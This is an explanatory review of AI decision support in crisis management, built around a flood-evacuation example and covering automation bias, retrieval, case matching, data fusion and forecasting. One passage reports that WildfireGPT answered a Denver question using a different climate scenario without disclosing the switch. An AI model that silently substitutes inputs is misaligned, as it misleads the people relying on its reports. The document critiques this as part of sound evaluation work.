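# AI decision support in crisis management: automation bias and the limits of machine-assisted situation awareness

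## What crisis leaders decide and what they need to know

Crisis management means preparing for, responding to and recovering from events that threaten a society's safety or basic functioning, such as floods, wildfires, epidemics and terrorist attacks. The people who run a response increasingly use decision support systems, software that informs or recommends decisions that a person then makes. Some forecast hazards, some find damaged buildings in satellite images, and newer ones summarise reports or answer questions in ordinary language. The crisis leader, the person with authority to decide, may be an incident commander at the scene, an emergency manager in a control room or a minister.

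A crisis leader may have to decide whether to evacuate a district as a river rises. Suppose it is nine in the evening, and 4,000 people live behind a levee whose top is at 7 metres on the local gauge. The water is at 5.8 metres and rising 20 centimetres an hour, so it will reach the top in six hours, at three in the morning. Moving everyone out takes five hours, so the emergency manager has until ten o'clock to give the order. If heavier rain upstream pushes the rise to 30 centimetres an hour, the water will reach the top at one o'clock, and even an order given at nine will be too late to get everyone out. If the rain stops, the same order will have put frail care-home residents on buses at night unnecessarily.

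### Crisis and emergency

SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by a group of European science academies for the European Commission, distinguishes crises from emergencies. An emergency is serious and requires immediate action, but its type recurs regularly enough for professionals to prepare for it. An event becomes a crisis when people believe that it gravely endangers the core values of a society or system, or its ability to keep working, and they must respond at once under deep uncertainty. Because the definition depends on perception, the same water level can be an emergency in a town that has flooded ten times and a crisis in a town that has never flooded. SAPEA itself uses the two words flexibly.

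People usually take longer over decisions with wider consequences, but when an event crosses that boundary, they have to make such decisions quickly. A town might spend years debating whether to move a district away from the river, but the emergency manager has one hour to decide whether to evacuate it.

More data would help less than expected, because much of the data leaders receive is only a proxy for what they want to know. As SAPEA points out, a satellite image may show how far a flood extends without showing how many people are trapped without safe drinking water. The stakes make decisions harder still, because a leader considering an evacuation must weigh the danger to residents who stay against the danger to patients who travel. A better forecast narrows that choice but does not settle it.

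The manager shares authority with other organisations. The water authority looks after the gauge and the levee, the police close roads, the ambulance service moves people who cannot walk, and the municipality opens shelters. SAPEA lists this dispersed authority as a typical condition of a crisis, along with broken infrastructure and strong public demand for legitimacy and trust.

### Situation awareness

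Experienced people under pressure seldom list the options, score each one and pick the best, as textbook decision theory prescribes. *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare* (Endsley and Jones, 1997), a study for the US Air Force, drew on the psychologist Gary Klein's research on fireground commanders, who rarely deliberated over alternatives. Once they recognized what kind of fire they faced, a suitable response came to mind. Formally weighing options suits well-defined problems with plenty of time. In the hour before ten o'clock, the quality of the decision depends mostly on how well the manager reads the situation.

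That reading is usually called situation awareness. The standard account comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, who argued in *Toward a theory of situation awareness in dynamic systems* (1995) that it has three levels: a person must notice what is going on, understand it, and be able to project what comes next.

Perception is the first level of situation awareness. The manager knows that the gauge reads 5.8 metres and the water is rising, rain is still falling upstream, a patrol has found a wet patch at the foot of the levee, and a fallen tree blocks one of the two roads out.

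Comprehension, the second level, means putting those pieces together in light of a goal, which here is to get everyone out before the water comes in. The wet patch suggests that water is seeping through the levee, which could then fail before the river reaches the top. The blocked road means that the evacuation will take longer than the estimated five hours.

The third level is projection, in which the manager predicts what will happen next. If nothing changes, water will come over the levee at three, though the levee may breach earlier, and cars will still be queuing on the one open road when it happens. Projection lets the manager identify the deadline, which now falls before ten o'clock.

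A person can manage one level of situation awareness and fail at the next. Endsley and Jones observe that a novice may perceive as much as a veteran but be far worse at combining it. A new duty officer could read the same gauge and hear about the same wet patch without knowing that the wet patch matters more. From experience, veterans build a mental model, an internal picture of how levees, rivers and traffic behave, which they use to decide what to look for and to fill gaps where data are missing. But a wrong model is very hard to give up, even when conflicting information arrives.

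Endsley and Jones note that aircrew have little use for their longitude and latitude; they need to know where they are relative to their base or target. Likewise, an emergency manager facing a flood has less use for the water level in metres than for the time left to start an evacuation, which is the hours until the water arrives minus the hours an evacuation takes. A decision support system can calculate and display that time, which spares the manager some arithmetic during the crisis. But the manager then receives comprehension and projection already worked out, along with any mistakes in them.

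Critics have called the concept of situation awareness circular, because an investigator can explain an operator's error by a loss of awareness and then cite the error as proof of that loss. This objection applies to accident reports written that way, but much less to studies that measure awareness separately, for instance by stopping a simulation and asking people what is happening and what they expect next.

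### The common operational picture

When several agencies respond to a crisis, someone has to give them all the relevant facts. The common operational picture is the shared display or report everyone works from, typically a map with a checklist of the operation's main features. The US Department of Energy's *Common Operating Picture (COP)* defines it as an overview that gives the incident commander and any supporting agencies consistent information. On the night of the flood, it would show the river level, the blocked road, the buses and the shelters with free beds.

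Responders to two attacks lacked a shared picture of what was happening. At the World Trade Center in 2001, fire commanders on the ground lacked information about the burning towers while police helicopter crews were filming them from above. When a gunman opened fire on a tram in Utrecht on 18 March 2019, groups at different locations each formed a partial picture of events. Wolbers treats this as a recurrent problem in command structures as they expand.

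People who see the same information on their screens can still interpret it differently. Wolbers and Boersma found this in *The Common Operational Picture as Collective Sensemaking*, for which they observed ten exercises in the Netherlands where commanding officers of the police, fire, medical and municipal services met in a field command centre. In one session, a fire officer found asbestos, took measurements and arranged decontamination of the street. For the municipal officer, asbestos required a separate procedure and a hazardous materials expert, but nobody had thought to pass on the information. The municipal officer said afterwards that hearing about it earlier would have changed the municipal response.

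Wolbers and Boersma conclude that designers wrongly treat the common operational picture as an information warehouse from which each service takes what it needs. They prefer to see it as a trading zone, where services with different jargon and priorities negotiate a workable agreement, sometimes over the size of an evacuation zone. In the river town, the police may want a zone small enough to cordon off, while the water authority wants to include every low-lying street. They can use a shared map to discuss where the boundary should go. Agreement is unlikely to be easier in a real disaster than in an exercise, where nobody suffers for a poor decision. Steen-Tveit and Munkvold (2021), in *From common operational picture to common situational understanding*, found a similar obstacle in extreme weather, where responders' different mandates, objectives and tools make it hard to build a common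 picture at all.

Endsley and Jones define team situation awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness that their responsibilities require. One member's knowledge cannot make up for another's gap. If the police know about the blocked road and the bus coordinator does not, the team's awareness is deficient. Shared situation awareness is narrower, and is the degree to which members have the same view of the things that more than one of them needs to know. The bus coordinator does not need the police radio roster, and telling everyone everything would make the important facts harder to find.

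If two people disagree about the state of the river, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement gives them a reason to check. Endsley and Jones consider it most dangerous when both hold the same wrong view. Nothing prompts them to check, so they may continue until an outside event reveals the mistake. Software can create this situation. A faulty forecast on one official's laptop may start an argument, but if it appears on the common operational picture, every agency can make the same mistake at once, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

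### What a machine can take over

In 2000 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the path from information to action into four functions, any of which a machine can perform in part or in full. In the evacuation they look like this:

- Gathering information: gauges, rain radar and drones feed the control room, and software sorts emergency calls by street.
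- Analysing it: a model turns the readings into a water level for each hour of the night and a map of the streets that would flood.
- Choosing: software compares evacuating now, waiting an hour and moving only the care home, and recommends one of them.
- Acting: the system sends a warning to every phone in the district or closes a floodgate.

The degree of automation is how much of this work the machine does. It can differ from function to function, so a town might automate all of its information gathering but leave every decision to people. Awareness exists only in a person's mind, however, and someone who hands over more of the work and merely supervises it can lose track of what is happening. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

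SAPEA cautions that models of this kind assume a single operator in a stable setting, such as a pilot in a cockpit, whereas a crisis involves many people and machines interacting. In a flood, for example, the water authority's flood model, the police's traffic software and the ambulance dispatch system each have their own users. The traffic software could send evacuees down the road that the ambulances need, even if every system worked as designed.

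Two further terms describe how much control people keep. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves it. For example, the system drafts an evacuation warning, and the manager reads it and sends it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself within set limits while a person watches and can step in. In this case, the warning goes out once the forecast passes a threshold, unless the manager cancels it. Some hazards leave too little time for a person to approve a warning. An earthquake warning, for instance, may come only seconds before the shaking.

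Most decision support keeps a human in the loop, at least formally. SAPEA reports from research on human control that this preserves the leader's authority only as far as the leader can understand and question the advice. An emergency manager who approves every recommendation unread keeps the formal power to decide but has little real control over the decision.

### Relying too much and too little

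Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. A manager shows it by seeing a green light on the flood display and not asking anyone about the levee. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named the tendency in the 1990s, in research on cockpit automation.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An omission error is a failure to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, debris jams a water-level gauge, no alarm sounds, and the manager orders nothing even though residents are phoning in about water in their cellars. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the machine despite available evidence against it. For example, the software recommends the riverside road, and the manager sends the buses down it even though a patrol has already reported it under water.

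Complacency means checking a machine less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. For example, after a winter of accurate readings, the duty officer might compare the gauge with the painted staff on the bridge only once a shift, even on a night when the river is rising 20 centimetres an hour. If the gauge is working, the officer sees the same number a more careful colleague would, so the complacency becomes apparent only when the gauge is faulty. Researchers disagree about how separate complacency and automation bias are, since both involve too little attention to anything besides the machine.

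People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting machine advice they had good reason to follow. For example, a manager might dismiss a flood model's forecast and trust a hunch because the model raised a false alarm last month, even though its record over many floods is better than that of the manager's hunches. Whether this counts as aversion depends on what the manager could have known at the time, so a poor reason for dismissing the forecast remains poor even if the river happens not to overflow.

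Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Telling the manager to trust the system less would prevent some commission errors but increase aversion. To rely on the system appropriately, the manager needs to be able to tell a sound recommendation from an unsound one within the hour, which requires at least a rough knowledge of how the software handled the gauge readings, the old flood reports and the calls from the cellars.

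## How documents, past cases and sensor readings become advice

During a flood, a decision support system can draw on the town's documents, records of earlier floods, and live readings from the river and the streets. Different software processes each source, and the system combines the outputs only near the end, in a list of options on the emergency manager's screen. By then, a mistake in any one of them is hard to spot.

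### The case for such tools

*AI and crisis leadership* (McNulty, Spisak and colleagues, 2024) uses the POP-DOC Loop to argue for AI in crisis leadership. The loop has six steps: perceive, orient, predict, decide, operationalise and communicate. The paper identifies possible uses for AI at every step, from gathering information and putting it in context to carrying out a decision and explaining it to the public. Context here includes social determinants, the living conditions that affect how badly an event hits people.

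In the river town, software that already forecasts the water level and compares the options might also identify streets where few households own a car and schedule the buses. The leader then repeats the loop, because the buses have changed the traffic and the river has risen further. Such tools are appealing because nobody with one hour to decide can read every plan and listen to every call. McNulty and colleagues offer their account to start a discussion, without firm predictions, and close with AI's limitations. Their account gives a reason to try such tools but doesn't provide evidence that they help.

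*Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) reviews 51 peer-reviewed studies in four groups: decision support, coordination of tasks and resources, trust and transparency, and simulation and training. Domfeh and Dancy conclude that AI may improve situation awareness and speed up decisions, but that decision support systems often have too few labelled examples, rely heavily on experts and transfer poorly from one type of disaster to another. They meant to exclude purely theoretical papers, yet several of the works they describe are conceptual frameworks with little or no testing, so the number of systems with a real track record is well below 51.

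### Documents

The town has an evacuation plan, levee inspection reports, after-action reports (accounts of what went well and badly in earlier events), tonight's situation reports and perhaps some research papers. A large language model, an AI model trained on vast amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language, may not have been trained on any of these documents. Without them, it will answer a question about the town's levee with something plausible about levees in general.

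The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first fetches relevant passages from a chosen set of documents and the language model then answers from them. Most of the preparation happens before the crisis. The software splits each document into chunks, often about a paragraph long, because whole reports are too long to include with every question. An embedding model converts each chunk into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and an index stores the chunks with their numbers.

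Suppose the manager types, "There is a wet patch at the foot of the levee. What should we do?" The software converts the question into a list of numbers in the same way and looks for the chunks whose lists are closest to it. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists, (e · q) / (|e| |q|), where e is the chunk's list and q is the question's. It equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and falls towards 0 when they have little in common. This search is fast but rough, so a slower model re-ranks the candidate chunks by comparing each one directly with the question. The language model receives the question and the best few chunks, then writes the answer.

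*Knowledge-Grounded Agentic Large Language Models for Multi-Hazard Understanding from Reconnaissance Reports* (Kuai, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built on reports by teams who had inspected the sites of 90 disasters. The index held 1,536 numbers for each chunk. The fast search picked 50 chunks and the slower one kept five. On 5,776 true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, where blind guessing would score about 41%, one mid-sized language model scored 65% without any documents and 84% with ordinary retrieval. A fuller version reached 94.5%. That version checked whether the passages were sufficient, searched the web if they were not, and could rephrase the question and try again, up to five times. An average answer took 20 seconds instead of four, which is fast enough even for a manager who has only an hour.

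Those scores probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. Another language model wrote the questions from paragraphs of the same reports, so a passage containing the answer almost always existed. The manager cannot be sure that any report covers the wet patch. Also, only nine of the 90 events were floods, while 58 were earthquakes.

How the software splits documents affects its accuracy. When Kuai and colleagues split the reports into single factual statements, accuracy was 72%, compared with about 91% for ordinary paragraphs and 94.5% when a language model grouped related statements together. Isolated statements lose the conditions that apply to them. For example, if the levee manual advises piling sandbags around a wet patch, and the next sentence restricts this to patches where the water runs clear, a chunk with only the first sentence is dangerous.

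The search can also miss a relevant passage. The manual may call the wet patch "seepage at the landside toe", and embeddings are good but imperfect at matching different wordings. If the right passage ranks sixth and the software passes only the top five to the language model, the model answers without it. The answer will still read smoothly, and nothing in it will show that a passage is missing.

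Old plans cause a different problem, because the search ranks documents by similarity of meaning, regardless of date. Suppose the town's 2014 plan allows three hours to evacuate a district that then had 2,400 residents, while the current plan allows five hours for 4,000. The two plans use almost the same words, so the search will rate them almost equally, and the manager may get the shorter time. Dating documents and removing superseded ones prevents this, but someone has to do it before a flood.

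Even when a language model has the right passages, it may add claims that none of them supports. The system of Kuai and colleagues makes this more likely when five rounds of searching find nothing adequate, because it then answers from the language model's general training. That is sensible in a quiz, where a wrong guess does no harm, but a manager asking about a levee would be better served by a message that the search had failed. Links to the source passages allow some checking, though each one the manager opens takes minutes from the time available to decide.

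Retrieval may also make a small language model's answers worse. The smallest model Kuai and colleagues tried, with about a billion parameters, did worse with retrieved passages than without them, apparently because it could not handle the extra text. A town that keeps a small model on a laptop in case the network fails would want to test for this.

Some questions, such as "How often has the river passed six metres since 1990?", need a count that no passage contains, so the system has to query a database. *AI4Fire* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on questions about American wildfire records, first with nothing to consult and then with a tool for querying the database. The tool raised every model's accuracy from at most 16% to at least 88%. Most of the two weakest models' remaining mistakes came from guessing the database's date format. A query with the wrong date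 format can return no results, which is easy to misread as meaning that the event has never happened.

### Past cases

Case-based reasoning software finds the past events most like the present one and adapts what people did then, much as a veteran commander recognises a familiar situation. Kebair (2014), in *Towards a Multiagent Decision Support System for crisis Management*, states the underlying assumption that similar situations will probably have similar consequences. In a flood, the system takes a description of the current event as a set of features and returns a ranked list of earlier floods with the actions taken and the results.

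To rank them, the software needs a number for resemblance. A common choice is a weighted sum:

S = Σ wᵢ × sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the similarity on one feature, from 0 (nothing alike) to 1 (identical), and wᵢ is the importance of that feature. The weights add up to 1. One simple way to get sᵢ is to take the difference between the two events, divide it by the largest difference the designers allow for, and subtract the result from 1. With limits of 30 centimetres an hour, 5,000 people and 10 hours, two earlier floods compare with tonight's like this:

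| Feature | Tonight | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| River rise | 20 cm an hour | 23 cm an hour (0.9) | 8 cm an hour (0.6) |
| People exposed | 4,000 | 1,000 (0.4) | 3,500 (0.9) |
| Warning time | 6 hours | 4 hours (0.8) | 9 hours (0.7) |

Suppose the designers gave river rise a weight of 0.5, people exposed 0.3 and warning time 0.2. Case A then scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.73, and case B scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.71, so case A is the better match. If they had instead given river rise and people exposed 0.4 each, case B would be the better match, scoring 0.74 to case A's 0.68.

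If officials in case A moved only a care home and officials in case B evacuated everyone, the two sets of weights point the manager towards different decisions on identical facts. With the weight for warning time fixed at 0.2, the two cases tie when river rise has a weight of 0.475, which requires moving only 0.025 from one feature to the other. Few experts could defend a weight to that precision. Showing both cases with their scores, rather than only the higher-scoring case, lets the manager see how close they were and at least gives a reason to look again.

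The table does not include the wet patch. If the people who recorded the old floods had no field for seepage, the software cannot match cases on it, even though it would matter to a levee engineer. Outcomes are also weaker evidence of a good decision than they seem. The levee in case A may have held because the rain stopped at midnight. Moving only the care home would then have been a lucky decision, but the database may have recorded it as a good one.

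The next step is adaptation, which is harder than matching. Case A involved a quarter as many people, so its bus schedule will not work tonight, and quadrupling the number of buses will not help if they all have to use one road.

Evidence from wildfires suggests caution about giving a language model similar past cases. Zhao and colleagues had six language models forecast how many people would be working on a fire the next day. In half of the runs, the models also received up to six similar days from earlier fires, along with what happened next. These cases made the forecasts worse for five of the six models. On 284 and 259 of the 300 test days, two of the models just multiplied today's staffing by the median change in the cases shown. That calculation alone was off by an average of about 25% of a fire's usual staffing. Assuming that tomorrow's staffing would match today's was off by about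 15%, and none of the models did better than that, with or without the cases.

A revised matching rule lowered the error for all six models, and the four stronger ones then did about as well as they had with no cases. Poor matches had therefore caused much of the added error. Staffing is a narrow test because it changes slowly, so assuming it will stay the same as today is already a strong forecast. An emergency manager who reads why an earlier evacuation jammed could learn something that a median would not show.

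### Live data

Documents and past cases describe what people knew before the current crisis. Gauges, satellites, drones, emergency calls and social media provide information about the crisis itself. Data fusion combines thousands of these readings, pictures and messages, which vary widely in quality, into a timestamped map of what is happening where.

Sensor readings are the easiest input to handle. The software checks that a reading is physically possible, compares it with the gauges upstream and passes it to a forecasting model. *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* (Matias and Brandt, 2026) reports that Google forecasts river floods up to seven days ahead in around 150 countries, including on rivers without gauges. The company has also used a language model to turn millions of public reports into a dataset for predicting urban flash floods. These are Google's own figures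 for coverage and lead time, and they don't measure how often the forecasts are right.

To classify images of a flood, software labels each patch of a satellite or drone picture as water or dry land, often by comparing it with an earlier picture of the same place. This method fails when something hides the water from the camera, such as cloud or tree cover, or grass over seepage at the foot of a levee.

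Zhao and colleagues tested whether language models that accept images could spot smoke in frames from fixed cameras. When the models also received an earlier, clear frame from the same camera, they found between 4 and 21 more of the 112 frames with smoke and missed none they had found without it. But four of the six models also raised more false alarms on frames without smoke.

Messages from the public are the messiest source, and people used to sort them by hand. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, residents sent 3,584 reports to Ushahidi, a free platform that maps such reports. *Crisis Analytics* (Qadir, Ali and colleagues, 2016) describes how volunteers used these reports to alert a unit of US Marines, who rescued two women and a seven-year-old girl from under a collapsed supermarket.

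AIDR, short for Artificial Intelligence for Disaster Response, automated part of this sorting. Volunteers labelled a small batch of tweets as relevant or not, a classifier learned from their labels and sorted the rest, and further labels improved it as the event went on. Domfeh and Dancy report that it reached an AUC of 80% after an earthquake in Pakistan, which means it ranked a randomly chosen relevant message above a randomly chosen irrelevant one about 80% of the time. That is good enough to help decide what to read first, but much too weak for deciding what to delete. Volunteers also get tired, and the method needs a steady supply of them.

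Once the software has classified a message, it has to locate the incident. A caller who reports "water by the old mill" may be looking at it from a hill across the river, so the phone's position may differ from the water's. A post may carry no position at all, or name a street that exists in two districts. An error can send a boat to the wrong place, and a wrong location looks the same on the map as a correct one.

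Next the software removes duplicates. Ten people may report the same flooded cellar, and counting them as ten cellars would distort both the picture and any estimate of how likely a real emergency is. Kebair's system has a measure that suits this job, although it used the measure to group related facts in a simulated earthquake. It multiplies three scores for a pair of reports: closeness in meaning, in time and in place. For time the score is

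P = 4e^(−0.2t) / (1 + e^(−0.2t))²

where t is the gap between the reports. The score for place has the same form, with distance instead of time. If the unit is a minute, reports at the same moment score 1, reports five minutes apart about 0.79, and reports 20 minutes apart about 0.07.

Because the scores are multiplied, one low value makes the total low. Two calls about a flooded cellar at the same address, five minutes apart, score 0.79 and are probably about the same cellar. If the second call used the same words but came from an address 20 distance units away, the score would be about 0.06. The weighted sum used for past floods lets a strong feature make up for a weak one. That would be a mistake here, because similar wording doesn't mean that two distant calls are about the same cellar. If two trapped neighbours call within a minute of each other, the software may still merge their calls,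 and a rescue crew will then leave after helping only one of them.

Finally, the software has to reconcile sources that disagree. A standard method weights each source by one over the square of its usual error. Suppose the gauge reads 5.8 metres and is usually within 0.1 metres of the truth, while software that reads the painted staff on the bridge through a camera gets 6.1 metres and is usually within 0.3. The gauge then gets nine times the camera's weight, and the combined estimate is 5.83 metres.

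This works well until the trusted source fails. If debris jams the gauge at 5.8 while the river climbs to 6.4, and the camera reads 6.4 correctly, the combined estimate is only 5.86. At 20 centimetres an hour, the display would give the manager nearly six hours before the water tops the levee, when only three remain. The two readings differ by far more than their usual errors can explain, and a well-designed system would flag the disagreement instead of averaging the readings.

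Merging numbers with text and images is even harder. In *Using artificial intelligence methods and models for communication to manage crisis situations*, Leoshchenko, Subbotin and Oliinyk propose combining neural networks suited to time series, text and images to form one general picture. Their proposal is mostly a design. In their survey of the field, they rate the maturity of crisis detection as high and that of system integration as low. This fits with how most tools handle one kind of data well and leave people in the control room to combine the different kinds.

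### Research joined to hazard data

Since 2025, several groups have tried to connect scientific literature directly to data about a particular place or event. *A RAG-Based Multi-Agent LLM System for Natural Hazard Resilience and Adaptation* (Xie, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes WildfireGPT, which does this for wildfires in the United States. A journal version appeared as *MARSHA* (2025). Users first tell the system their profession, location, timescale and concerns. It then proposes a plan of analysis for them to correct, and carries out the plan using research abstracts, fire weather projections, census figures, records of fires from 2015 to 2023 and fire histories from tree rings. Maps show the data within 36 kilometres of the chosen location.

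Xie and colleagues compared WildfireGPT with two other tools on ten requests for local data. WildfireGPT supplied data for nine and got eight of those right. Perplexity, a general search tool, got two right out of eight, even though the testers could upload the data files to it. It used reports about wildfire danger in Europe for Beaverton, Oregon. The comparison favours WildfireGPT somewhat, because the requests came from its own case studies, and the experts in those studies worked at Argonne National Laboratory, which helped to build it.

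WildfireGPT gave its one wrong answer when a user asked about fire risk in Denver under a high-emissions climate scenario. The database held only a lower-emissions scenario, and WildfireGPT used this near match without mentioning the switch. Its figures may all have matched the database, but they were for the wrong scenario. It did disclose missing data when another request called for 150 years of fire records from Naperville, Illinois, stating that it had none and suggesting alternatives.

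WildfireGPT uses projections and past records, and has no live feed of a fire in progress. *Proof of Concept* (2026), which presents another wildfire tool, notes that WildfireGPT is not mainly meant for real-time operational reports. It is better suited to a planner deciding where to clear brush over the next ten years than to a commander fighting a fire. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne Resilience AI Assistant* describes WildfireGPT as the first proof of concept in a wider project on natural hazards and infrastructure, with support from the US Departments of Homeland Security and Energy.

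*HazardWeaver* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the river town's problem. Different scientific models can forecast a flood, for example by extending the trend at the gauge or by simulating water flowing over the terrain. Each is valid only under certain conditions, which are scattered across papers and manuals. The system extracts these conditions from the literature and marks each one as satisfied, violated or unresolved for the current event. A model is eligible only if the event satisfies every required condition and the necessary data and software are available in compatible forms. A language model then chooses and runs one of the eligible models, which does the calculations. If no model is eligible, the system can decline to answer.

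It also repeats the check after every step. On the night of the flood, it should stop using a simulation that assumes an intact levee once the levee starts to give way. This works only if the literature states that assumption and somebody enters the patrol's report.

Zhu and colleagues tested HazardWeaver on 141 cases drawn from published hazard data, counting a case as a success only if the output was correct and the choice of method was valid. HazardWeaver succeeded on 89.4% of the cases, while the best of ten rival systems, running on the same language model, succeeded on 41.1%. On 40 cases where the eligible methods could change partway through, repeating the check raised success from 15% to 90% with the best language model, but only from 16% to 41.5% on average across five models.

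HazardWeaver's lead over its rivals on the benchmark is probably larger than it would be in practice, because Zhu and colleagues also designed the benchmark, and its criteria for a valid choice are the same kind that HazardWeaver uses to make one. Floods were the clearest weak point with every language model they used. The cases came from datasets rather than from emergency managers who needed advice at the time.

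### From picture to ranked options

By quarter past nine, each part of the system has something to contribute to the manager's decision. The live picture puts the water at the top of the levee at three and shows one of the two roads blocked. The current evacuation plan allows five hours for the whole district with both roads open, and two hours for the care home. In case B, a closed road added half an hour, so the software estimates five and a half hours for everyone. It can now compare the options:

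| Option at 9.15 | Finished at | Result if the water arrives at 3.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate everyone now | 2.45 | 15 minutes to spare |
| Wait an hour, then evacuate everyone | 3.45 | 45 minutes too late |
| Move only the care home now | 11.15 | Care home safe, everyone else still there |

A language model can turn this into a short briefing, with evacuation now at the top and a reason beside each option. The order depends partly on how the ranking software weighs the risks of moving people against the risks of leaving them in place. Somebody chose those weights, possibly years ago and in another city. SAPEA regards the use of AI for moral decisions as contested, because AI has no mandate to make such trade-offs.

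If the search had returned the 2014 plan, the estimated evacuation time would have been three hours, plus half an hour for the blocked road. An evacuation that started at quarter past ten would then finish at quarter to two, with more than an hour to spare. Waiting would look safe and might save 4,000 people from a night in a shelter, so the software could well rank it first. One outdated page would have reversed the advice, even though the gauge, the map, the past case and the arithmetic were all correct.

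DisasterResponseGPT was an early attempt to have a language model write disaster response plans. Its developers, Goecks and Waytowich, supplied the model with response guidelines. Domfeh and Dancy recount that a user described the event and within seconds received several plans to check. With such a tool, the slow step is no longer drafting but checking. Verifying one plan against the roads, buses and beds actually available may take 15 minutes, so a manager who asks for three may spend most of the available time checking them.

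Responders worked with machine-made plans in the field before language models could write them. After the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, the relief organisation Rescue Global used software from ORCHID, a British research project on teams of people and AI. According to SAPEA, volunteers and machine learning together filtered, classified and located incoming reports, and a shared display combined them with satellite images and social media. The system ran on linked laptops in a control centre that the team had set up in the disaster zone. Under severe time pressure, the responders let the software draft a first plan and then refined it. The software then monitored the plan and checked whether its assumptions were still true. This freed people to try several scenarios and change the plan sooner.

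SAPEA credits the deployment with helping to save lives, but does not compare the results with what Rescue Global would have achieved without it. Nick Jennings, a member of the group that wrote SAPEA's review, was also lead author of the 2014 paper on human-agent collectives, the idea that the deployment put into practice. SAPEA does acknowledge one shortcoming, which is that responders had to change how they worked because the software could not adapt to them.

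The river town would benefit from monitoring the assumptions behind its plan. The plan to evacuate everyone by quarter to three assumes that the river keeps rising at 20 centimetres an hour, that the second road stays open and that the levee holds until the water reaches the top. Software can monitor the gauge and the traffic all night, but it has no sensor on the wet patch, so the assumption about the levee stays unchecked until a patrol returns to inspect it and reports back.

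## How reliable the advice is when events are rare or new

The river town's plan depends on a forecast of how much more rain will fall upstream and when the river will reach the top of the levee. AI does well on questions like these because weather happens every day and instruments have recorded it for decades. It is much harder to predict whether this levee will fail tonight, since it may never have failed before.

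### Weather, storms and floods

Traditional weather models solve the equations of atmospheric physics on a supercomputer. AI weather models learn from past records how the atmosphere tends to change from one state to the next, and can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics chip. Forecasters can run either kind as an ensemble, a set of perhaps 50 forecasts that differ slightly, and use the share of runs in which an event occurs as its probability. If the river overflows the levee in 5 of 50 runs, the forecast chance is 10%.

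The best AI ensembles are now more accurate than physics-based ones at everyday forecasting. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two AI ensembles with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), using temperatures over land in 2022. Three days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 17% and 25% better on a measure that compares the whole range of forecast temperatures with the temperature that occurred. A standard statistical correction improved the physics ensemble by 14%, so part of that lead is easy to match.

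Hurricane tracks are a stricter test because the US National Hurricane Center scores every forecast against the storm's actual path. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecast Verification Report* that in 2025 a Google DeepMind model slightly beat the center's official Atlantic track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead, and led in the eastern Pacific from 48 to 120 hours ahead. By 6 September 2026 it was up to 30% more accurate than the official forecast at five days, according to *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) from Local 10, a Florida television station. The center helped develop the model and its forecasters consult it, so these figures don't compare people and a machine working separately.

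A storm's strength is harder to forecast than its position. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested FGN, the model behind one of the two ensembles in the temperature study. For about 90% of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025, FGN gave the storm's actual positions a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble did, but it tended to underestimate peak winds. Local 10 reports that ECMWF's own AI model forecast strength less accurately than a simple average of past storms would have. The model's developers introduced a correction in August 2026 that cut the error to a third of its previous level in tests on 2025 storms, but at first it applied only to the model's single forecast, not its ensemble. A coastal town may therefore get an excellent forecast of where a hurricane will make landfall but a poor forecast of its wind speed.

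Crisis leaders need steady forecasts as well as accurate ones. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its forecasts jumped from one run to the next while the official forecast moved steadily east. Forecasters at the center knowingly give up some accuracy for this steadiness, because officials can't order an evacuation, cancel it six hours later and then order it again.

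The evidence for floods is thinner. Matias and Brandt state that Google can forecast flash floods in cities up to 24 hours ahead, but this is again a lead time, not a success rate. SAPEA cautions that a system that forecasts floods well in one river basin may fail in another with different hydrology, sensors or historical records. Good results for temperature don't show that AI can forecast floods, since temperature varies smoothly from place to place. Wessel and colleagues leave open whether AI can forecast extreme rain beyond anything on record. The town's water authority would want to test such a model on past floods of its own river before relying on it.

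### What one alarm is worth

An alarm is weaker evidence when the event is rare, even if the detector works as its makers promise. Suppose a town has a detector that checks its levee for signs of failure, and the levee is failing in 1 of every 1,000 checks. The detector catches 95% of failures and raises a false alarm in 2% of the checks on a safe levee. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the levee is failing is about 4.5%, though many people would put it near 95%.

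Out of 100,000 checks, the levee is failing in 100, and the detector catches 95 of those. In the other 99,900 the levee is safe, but 2% of them, or 1,998, still produce an alarm. Of 2,093 alarms, then, only 95 are real. Bayes' rule gives the same result in one line:

P(failure | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 0.045

The 0.001 in this formula is the base rate, which is how often an event occurs regardless of the evidence in a particular case. Leaving it out makes 95% look like the answer.

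An alarm that is false 21 times out of 22 is still useful. It raises the estimated chance of failure 45-fold, which easily justifies sending a patrol, though perhaps not moving 4,000 people. The absence of an alarm is also useful, because it lowers the estimate to about 1 in 20,000.

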